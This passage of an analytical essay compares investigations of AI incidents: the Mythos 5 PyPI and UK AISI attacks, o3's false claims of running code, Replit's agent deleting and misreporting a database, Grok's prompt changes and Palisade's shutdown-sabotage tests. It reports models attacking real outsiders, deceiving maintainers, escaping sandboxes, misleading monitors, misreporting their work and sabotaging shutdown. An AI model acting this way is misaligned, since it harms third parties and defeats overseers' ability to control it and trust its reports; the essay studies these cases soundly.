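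Recognizing that the company was real contributed to the model's decision to stop. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The second result partly measures whether a model will act on reasoning that someone else wrote for it.

In another edit, the researchers told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. This tested whether it was attacking for its own sake or only to finish its task. The model quit within four turns in every re-run that started where its target had gone down, and within ten turns in 40% of re-runs that started later, where its reasoning had gone back and forth on whether the internet was real. Many of the attacks thus depended on the model having no approved way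 out. The early Opus 4.6 also lacked one, because its command to quit was broken. Anthropic did not report this test for Mythos 5, where it would have helped to show how far persistence alone explains the PyPI attack.

### Signals from inside the models

The tests so far rely on the models' text and actions. Anthropic also used two interpretability tools to look for signs that Mythos 5's internal activity contradicted its text. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into a paragraph of plain English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

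Sentences that described the environment as simulated contained no hedging, but the template lens showed words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions also hinted at uncertainty. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions, but for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder described it as real. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's description referred to a real one.

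Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The autoencoder sometimes produces false descriptions, and the template lens only gives scores for single words. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Anthropic gives no comparison figure for the 19%, so readers cannot tell how often the autoencoder describes things as real when nothing is wrong. An activation could also represent that a page looks like a genuine payment page even if the model has not concluded that it is one.

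The autoencoder also described some of Mythos 5's answers to the researchers' questions as rationalizations. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless, or about 4%. Anthropic points out that "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

For the internal research model, the researchers tried to rule this out with a comparison. They asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 answers, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 carried a stable signal of rationalization. The researchers found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were only the 15 remaining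 answers to the same question, the comparison is weak, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a set of 15 answers would contain no signal about half the time.

These tools are the only tests here that do not depend on the model's words or its choice of action. However, Anthropic writes that it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although written reasoning had misled the company in July.

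### Rebuilding the scenario from the start

Restarting a transcript shows how a model behaves in one situation it has already got into. To find out how readily models got into such situations, Anthropic built new exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor created the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

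Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The margins of error are about six to eight percentage points, so Mythos 5 clearly differs from the two later models, but they can't be distinguished from each other. The rates for two earlier models were lower still, at 22% for Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company four times, and 21% for Opus 4.6, so the results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that the models have steadily improved.

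A second set of exercises, on ordinary programming and data work, measured how often models tried to escape their sandboxes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

The rebuilt exercises provide little evidence about whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs it considered the whole environment simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people it met were bots or actors. This looks like the pattern of the original incident, except that here Mythos 5 was right. An honest model that had noticed clues, such as messages obviously written by an AI, would have produced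 the same reasoning.

The 82% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was looking for misbehavior and Anthropic does not know how often real users' tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission.

### Weak points in the method

The researchers used AI graders to classify most of the reasoning, answers and actions, and could not check every result by hand. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the reasoning, but about 50% without it. A grader that read the same arguments could make the same mistake.

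Anthropic argues that comparisons between conditions are safer because a grader that is too lenient in one condition will probably be too lenient in the other. This holds only if the edit doesn't also affect the grader. Signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote about it, which might have changed how a grader judged its actions.

The absolute rates are less reliable. At action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time in a test that looked only at the next turn, and it went outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in a five-turn test from the same point. The tests measured slightly different things, so quoting either number as "the" rate would give a false impression of precision.

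When a re-run lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the results of the tool calls. After receiving evidence that the internet was real, the model being tested therefore interacted with an imitation of it. If it noticed something odd in the made-up results and concluded that it was in a simulation, it would have been right, but researchers might have thought it was stubbornly ignoring the evidence.

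A restarted model also inherits the record of everything that happened before, and if that includes a long series of its own attacks, it may continue because of them. Anthropic's tests with other models show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time when given Mythos 5's transcript up to action 67, whereas Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost never declined when given the internal model's transcript up to just before it attacked its neighbors. A model's willingness to continue an inherited plan seems to depend a great deal on what the plan is.

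Anthropic also chose the points at which to restart, the edits, the questions and the results to publish. The findings contradicted its own July account and made its models look worse, which is some reason to believe them. Anthropic admits that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how to interpret the evidence. An outsider who took the other side in such a disagreement would need to rerun the tests.

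### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic has published one of the seven transcripts, from the Mythos 5 run. On July 30 it promised to release the transcript the following week, but it did not do so until September 9. The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter about the incident (Hakan, 2026).

Outsiders had already begun to check the event itself. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, who goes by Boyd, had identified the package as mlflow-ui. Hakan checked this against public records, which showed 19 downloads with the standard Python installer on July 18 and a quarantine within 18 minutes of publication. Anthropic reported 15 machines and a removal in under an hour, after correcting an earlier figure of about 90 minutes. The counts of 19 downloads and 15 machines are compatible, since one machine can download a package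 more than once.

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates from the same day, 12 days before Anthropic disclosed anything. It lists three versions of the package, as Anthropic does, and categorizes it as having "clearly malicious intent". That label describes what the code was built to do, and is consistent with every explanation of why Mythos 5 wrote it.

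With the transcript, anyone can now also check parts of the argument about belief. They can count how often Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, look up the passages Anthropic quotes, and show the tool results one at a time to people or to other models. Anthropic lightly redacted the transcript to protect the organizations involved, which could affect this last test because a result without a real company's name may look less real. In the internal model's case, replacing a real name with a fictional one eliminated the few re-runs in which the model backed off.

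Repeating the resampling is harder because it requires Mythos 5 without the filters that block hacking. Anthropic gives that access only to selected partners. Fable 5 is generally available, but its filters stop a session within the first 7,000 tokens of this transcript, before the attack begins. The interpretability tests require Mythos 5's weights, which only Anthropic can supply.

As of early December 2026, no outsider appears to have published a re-run of the PyPI incident. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on whether language models have concepts foreign to humans, cites the case as an example of a model's stated reasons differing from its internal state, but it relies on Anthropic's results without testing them. METR, which has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, is better placed to test those results.

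## Comparing two investigations of the same runs: the UK AI Security Institute incident

About a week after the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 attacked real people again while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute, which had the logs, and Anthropic, which had the weights, each published an analysis on October 23, 2026. The institute introduced its technical report in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

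### The August account

On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 attempts at a capture-the-flag exercise by agents running on seven models. In 10 of those attempts, an agent took actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations.

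| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When these failed, it concluded that the target network got software from the code-sharing site GitHub and looked there for a project to attack. It chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the code again.

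The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

The institute wrote that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, with a handful elsewhere. This can't mean the most serious run alone, which accounts for at most nine actions, since Sol's run accounts for two and the other eight Mythos 5 runs for at least one each. The activity may have continued across runs, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, so 9 out of 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go outside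 the exercise on its own.

Sol's two actions also depended partly on what another agent had left behind. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them and was published on August 4, one day after the institute informed OpenAI. Sol reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The server did not work as Sol intended. The statement mostly repeats the institute's findings and does not explain what Sol believed. But OpenAI wrote of a separate incident that its model had attacked a real website "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". Anthropic withdrew a very similar claim about Claude five weeks later.

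### What the test contributed

The institute acknowledged that it had created some of the conditions for the incident. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools. To measure what the models could do, it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some prompts were also misconfigured so that a network required for the intended solution was off limits, and an agent could not solve the task without breaking a rule.

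These faulty prompts do not explain every attack, because in some runs an agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The August post does not give the share of runs with attacks on outsiders under each kind of prompt, which a reader would need to measure how much the faulty prompts mattered.

XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with a faulty prompt. That network was part of the exercise, so the attempts did not target outsiders, but they are relevant to the model's motives. Even if the model believed that everything was simulated, the network was still forbidden. A model could reasonably have suspected that a rule that made its task impossible was a mistake, but it should then have reported the problem instead of ignoring the rule.

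In August the institute could not tell when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world, and wrote that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". The transcript of the most serious run fits either explanation. Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. It also invented identities and tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, which looks like an attempt to deceive real people. But an agent in a realistic hacking exercise might deceive simulated people in the same way, so the deception is weak evidence of what the model believed.

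Anthropic did not offer an explanation at first either. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. On August 31, before it had finished analyzing the institute's transcripts, Anthropic extended its explanation of its own incidents to this one.

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

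For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers restarted the most serious run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited a summary that replaced the earlier part of the transcript. In every version, they swapped words such as "personas" for neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainers were outside the exercise, and that an attack would affect real people. Each restarted run lasted up to 50 turns, and another model simulated the results of the agent's actions. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

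With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications on average to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section stating that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and that the agent must not attack them, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

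With samples of 25, the true rate could be as low as 89% with the 16 clarifications, and anywhere from about 3% to 31% with the prohibition added, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The 16 clarifications already stated that the maintainers were not authorized targets, so the last section mainly added an order. Mythos 5 usually obeyed the order but did not draw the same conclusion from the facts alone.

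One weakness of the test is that the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of them part of the attack, so the agent was reading contradictory notes. The researchers point out that operators would usually put rules about scope in the prompt, not in a summary. In some of the 25 attacks, the model may have followed its notes without thinking much about them.

This is more plausible given one of the clarifications, which was that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. A model intent on getting the flag by any means would have had a reason to try something else. The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's reasoning is biased toward completing its task. If so, the bias seems to be toward continuing its existing plan, even after that plan has stopped being useful.

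The result also seems to contradict Anthropic's replay of the PyPI attack, in which one added line stating that the host was on the real internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. But Anthropic put that line in a new tool result and followed the model for five turns, while the institute put its clarifications in a summary of past work, followed the model for 50 turns, and also counted preparing an attack as continuing. The two results are compatible if Mythos 5 responds to new information about its target but not to the same facts in a summary. Neither result supports a general claim about what the model does once it has information that a target is real.

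Other models did much the same, though less often. Across ten models, 42% of the restarted runs continued the attack. The other runs usually left the agent's earlier actions against the maintainer in place. In the main comparison, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends partly on the question, since only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

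This gap does not prove that the attacking models knew they were doing harm. The researchers asked their questions separately from the task, and asking about harm draws a model's attention to it. In the attacks, 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered whether it was doing harm.

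### The evidence for motivated reasoning

The institute also studied the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 types that its researchers considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise did authorize the attack. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, as it had during the PyPI attack.

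Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers infer that Mythos 5 was reasoning toward the answer that let it continue.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that answer. A model that reached the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its convenience would also have argued for it. A more convincing test would use a task that the model could continue only if its target was real. If Mythos 5 then argued just as badly that a simulated target was real, it would likely be because that conclusion was convenient.

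The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is better evidence. The researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, it more often called the maintainer simulated and said that the attack would help with its task. The researchers then had Opus 5 examine the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that what Mythos 5 had seen was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and neutral in six. Anthropic had found the same change in the same model during the PyPI attack.

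### Where the two analyses differ

The institute tested whether the incident was a one-off by placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. It had built this evaluation to test GPT-6 Astra before release, as described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs and Astra in 32% of 300. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for Sol and 1% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 tried once in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

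Anthropic looked more closely at the institute's other eight transcripts. According to XenoSpectrum, the company found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them and had tried to embed instructions for AI code reviewers in five. Anthropic judged the most serious run comparable to the PyPI attack, although the model had strayed somewhat less from its task.

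The table compares what the two organizations had published by the end of October.

| Question | The institute | Anthropic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions? | 9 of 43 | 9 of 43 | Agree |
| Which model behaved worst? | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Agree |
| What went wrong in the model? | Motivated reasoning, and actions that did not match its answers | Motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task | Differ in emphasis |
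| What did the test contribute? | Open internet access, no purpose-built monitoring, missing rules and some faulty prompts | A failure of operational security | Differ in emphasis |
| Did agents attack the institute's own systems? | No | Mythos 5 guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six runs | Possible conflict |
| Why do newer Claude models attack less? | Better alignment or more awareness of being tested | Better alignment training may have contributed | Conflict over how much credit training deserves |

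The conflict over the institute's systems may only be a matter of wording. If the password belonged to the machine the institute had assigned to the agent, guessing it would not have been an attempt to break out.

The disagreement about newer models matters more, because this evidence supports the safety of Anthropic's later models only if they would behave the same way outside a test. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often. To explain why it held back, Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Better training could explain this difference, but a model that suspected a test might give the same reasons.

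Looking only at runs in which a newer model never mentioned a test may not separate the explanations. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test on its own in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the thought. If it did not, the model suspected a test in many runs without writing that it did.

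### The institute's own interest

The institute was investigating an incident in a test it had designed, so it had an interest in readers blaming the model more than the test. Anthropic had the opposite interest. Each organization's concessions are therefore its most credible statements. The institute admitted that its design choices had enabled the behavior "to some degree", that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access, and that its monitoring had detected the activity only afterward. Anthropic accepted that its model's reasoning and willingness to do harm were part of the cause.

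The institute's August post still presents some of its choices favorably. It describes open internet access as standard in the institute's cybersecurity testing and common in the field, but later says that all the institute's other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. Both statements can be true, but the second makes the lack of these controls look less ordinary. The post also credits the institute's own procedures with identifying the behavior, although an outside developer had already warned about the malicious code while the agent was still running.

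The institute did look for further failures of its own, scanning about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during runs. The October 23 report mentions this work but covers only alignment failures, so someone who reads it alone will learn much more about the model's faults than about the test's.

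The report's main recommendation is that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. This also serves the institute's interests, since it would protect the value of its own simulated tests. But the researchers have a good reason for the recommendation. OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real, so such a statement does not show that a model is in a simulation. This finding doesn't establish how much evaluators should discount attacks by a model that correctly recognizes it is in a simulation.

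The two investigations were not fully independent. The institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked. The institute ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic had released, and used Opus 5 both to simulate the environment and to classify what the models did. A blind spot in Opus 5 could therefore affect the institute's results for every model, including OpenAI's.

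In August the institute planned a third investigation, by METR, and by October 23 it was giving METR the necessary transcripts and access. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. METR should be able to settle two of the open questions from the transcripts and prompts alone: how many of the 10 runs had a faulty prompt, and whose password Mythos 5 was trying to guess.

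## Reconstructing an episode with only public access

Most people who want to check a company's explanation have much less access than METR. They have their own sessions with the model, other people's screenshots, any instructions the company has published, and a public version of the model to test. With these they can often establish that a model's statement was false, and sometimes that a company's explanation was incomplete, but seldom why the model did what it did.

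### Work that o3 could not have done

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release. The lab could send the model questions, but it had no company records and could not read the chain of thought. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), describes a conversation in which a user asked for a random prime number. o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with code. When the user objected, o3 blamed a copying error. In other conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

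The researchers could tell without logs that these claims were false, because the version they were testing had no tool for running code. Few users can rule out a claim this way. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT could run Python, so a customer who doubted a similar claim would have had to find out whether the model had used the tool in that conversation.

Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models claimed to have taken actions they hadn't more often than its GPT models did, and suggested several reasons. Training may reward correct answers but not admissions that a model cannot do something. The software also removes a reasoning model's earlier reasoning before the next turn, so o3 may have no record of how it got an answer when a user asks. OpenAI confirms in o3's system card that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This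 is consistent with the first suggestion but doesn't show that training caused the false claims.

It is also unclear whether o3 was trying to fool anyone. A human expert who needed a prime number might well have used a laptop, so o3 may have been writing what such a person would write. A deceptive model could have written the same sentence, and Transluce could not see the reasoning that might have shown which explanation was right.

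### The database that Replit's agent said was gone

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. NDTV (2025) described the project as a 12-day experiment. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the app's live database. It then told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible.

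The agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin tried the rollback feature and it worked, according to Lemkin's posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025). A rollback includes "any database changes", according to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack (2025).

Other reports describe the recovery differently. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish-language blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. If the recovery was manual, the agent could have been right about the rollback feature. Lemkin's own post is the best evidence of how the data was recovered, since Lemkin was there and wrote it at the time.

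According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. A complete session log might show which, but screenshots of the answer cannot. If the agent had tried a rollback and received an error, its answer was an honest mistake. If it had never tried, it was guessing. If it had read that rollbacks cover databases and then said they did not, that would look much more like deception.

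Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and said that this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The separation would protect a customer's data whatever an agent's reasons for trying to delete it, but would not stop an agent from giving a false account of any damage.

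### One topic in every answer

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on Musk's social network, X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok answered by discussing attacks on white farmers. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025) reports that Golbeck concluded someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbots normally vary what they write and Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question was.

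CNBC reporters reproduced the behavior from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). This ruled out a faked screenshot or one user's unusual settings. The timing mattered because Grok had stopped by the next day, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that X appeared to have deleted the relevant replies.

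xAI said on May 15 that an employee had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. The change dated from 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Golbeck had therefore been right that a person had inserted something, although a line in a prompt is looser than hard-coding. Golbeck had also guessed that whoever did it had not meant the answer to come up so often.

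Outsiders could not verify xAI's claim that the change was unauthorized. xAI did not name the employee or say who else knew about the change. It had also blamed a single employee in February, when someone changed the prompt to stop Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. Two such incidents in three months could mean that xAI's controls were weak or that blaming an employee was a convenient excuse, and outsiders could not tell which from Grok's posts.

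### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Many users asked Grok what had happened. On Wednesday, its answer to CNBC was that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic, and that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence. On Thursday, its answer was that it had not been programmed to promote such ideas. Another answer gave the cause as a technical glitch involving its training data. Anyone who relied on these answers as evidence could have supported any of three explanations.

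The first answer cited posts by X users and news reports about Grok's behavior as evidence that someone had adjusted Grok. This conclusion was close to what xAI later admitted, but because it came from those posts and reports, it did not independently confirm the cause.

Models also tend to agree with the explanation a question suggests. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison relays a case in which a user of xAI's most expensive model asked for its system prompt and got only an error message. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and the model answered "Yes". Willison later added that the failure may have been a display bug, because the page apparently could not show the formatting marks in the prompt. If so, the model had agreed to a false explanation.

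A model often lacks the information it would need to explain its own behavior. Willison (2025) points out that a model's training data predate the latest version of the product it runs in, so it may know little about its own tools. It may also have lost access to its earlier reasoning, as Transluce suggested for o3. It can still write a plausible story from the conversation. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. People say such things after disasters, and the agent was trained on a great deal of human writing, so it could have produced the phrase without having panicked. When asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100 without using any defined scale.

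A model with a completely different fault could just as easily have written that it panicked, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Companies may be able to make such reports more useful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. An investigator could give these reports some weight after testing them on cases where the truth is known. Neither Grok nor Replit's agent came with such a test, so their answers were useful mainly as leads.

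### Grok's published prompts

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which gave outsiders better evidence to examine than Grok's answers. When Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" two months later, people immediately checked the published prompts and found a new line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the line to the weekend before and its removal to Tuesday, July 8. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, also linked the new prompt to a rightward shift in Grok's answers, but he told Fortune (2025) that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday.

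xAI blamed something else. In the statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI had removed lines one at a time to see which mattered, a method called ablation, and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human.

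Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the first of these lines and did not find it. This does not refute xAI's explanation, which implies that the instructions came in by a different route, but it does mean that the published prompts were not everything Grok was given. A user quoted in Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* had already suspected something similar, because Grok's answers had changed while the published prompts had not. Willison also noted that xAI was updating the collection by hand.

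Both explanations fit the timing, since the two changes came within about two days of each other. xAI's explanation could be tested against the dates of Grok's posts, because the outdated instructions could not have caused any post from before 11 p.m. on July 7. The outsiders' explanation could be tested from July 15, when xAI brought back a prompt with a line allowing politically incorrect answers. If that line alone had caused the outbursts, they should have resumed. But xAI had rebuilt the surrounding system by then, so a week without outbursts would be weak evidence against the outsiders' explanation.

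xAI's statement also described Grok mostly as an echo, which picked up extremist views from the posts it was answering. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges itself, as KnowTechie reported. Those examples count against the idea that Grok only repeated what users fed it. They count less against another part of the statement, which said that the instructions led Grok to voice unethical opinions in order to be engaging.

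Training data could also have contributed. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the researcher Solomon Messing said posts on X might have made the data more hateful over time, but nobody could be sure without seeing them. A gradual drift might explain why a few lines of instructions were enough to change Grok's behavior, but not why the change was so sudden. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. It did not publish its ablations, so outsiders could not check whether another model given the same three lines would have behaved as badly.

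Published prompts are more informative when researchers run them. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API (the interface for programmers), using system prompts xAI had published at different times. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A business version that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the published instructions could shift Grok's politics, because the reporters could change the prompt themselves. The test cannot explain "MechaHitler", because the lines xAI blamed were not among the prompts the reporters had.

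### Shutdown tests with the instructions in the open

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave outsiders much more material. In 2025 it had models solve a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The models had been told to allow the shutdown, but they could edit the script that would carry it out. In 100 runs per model, o3 sabotaged the shutdown seven times, OpenAI's programming model codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once.

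Palisade published its prompts, so anyone could see that it had told models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, two instructions that might conflict. Many people took sabotage of the shutdown script as a sign of self-preservation, but a model might instead have sabotaged it because it put the problems first.

These explanations predict different behavior if the instructions state which task has priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, told the models that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, including the problems. The sabotage disappeared in o3, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been trying to finish what they took to be their main task.

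This is strong evidence that the wording mattered for o3. If o3 still sabotaged 7% of runs, the chance of 100 clean runs would be less than one in a thousand. The result is very weak evidence for o4-mini, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would produce 100 clean runs about 37% of the time even with the same prompt.

The re-run does not rule out self-preservation, because a model with a weak tendency to protect itself might still obey a forceful order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also work for the company that makes Gemini, which gave them an interest in the milder explanation. But they also published the wording they used, so readers could check the explanation themselves.

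Palisade's researchers then ran more tests with clearer instructions. Several models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in some conditions in up to 97% of runs (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025). Clearer and more emphatic instructions affected the rate, which supports the ambiguity explanation. Wording that brought self-preservation to mind also affected it, which ambiguity about priorities does not easily explain. Models obeyed the instruction to allow a shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, even though a developer's most important rules normally go there. Palisade's first prompt was ambiguous, but that was apparently not the only cause of the interference.

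The two groups disagreed about motive but could still make progress because each could run the other's test. Nobody could run such tests for the Grok outbursts, even though Grok was one of the most public chatbots in the world.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare act

Someone who cannot reproduce a reported behavior may conclude that the report was false or exaggerated. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something alarming on each run. The chance that it does not happen in n independent runs is 0.999^n, which is about 90% for 100 runs and 37% for 1,000. By the rule of three, a researcher needs about 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

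| How often the act occurs | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
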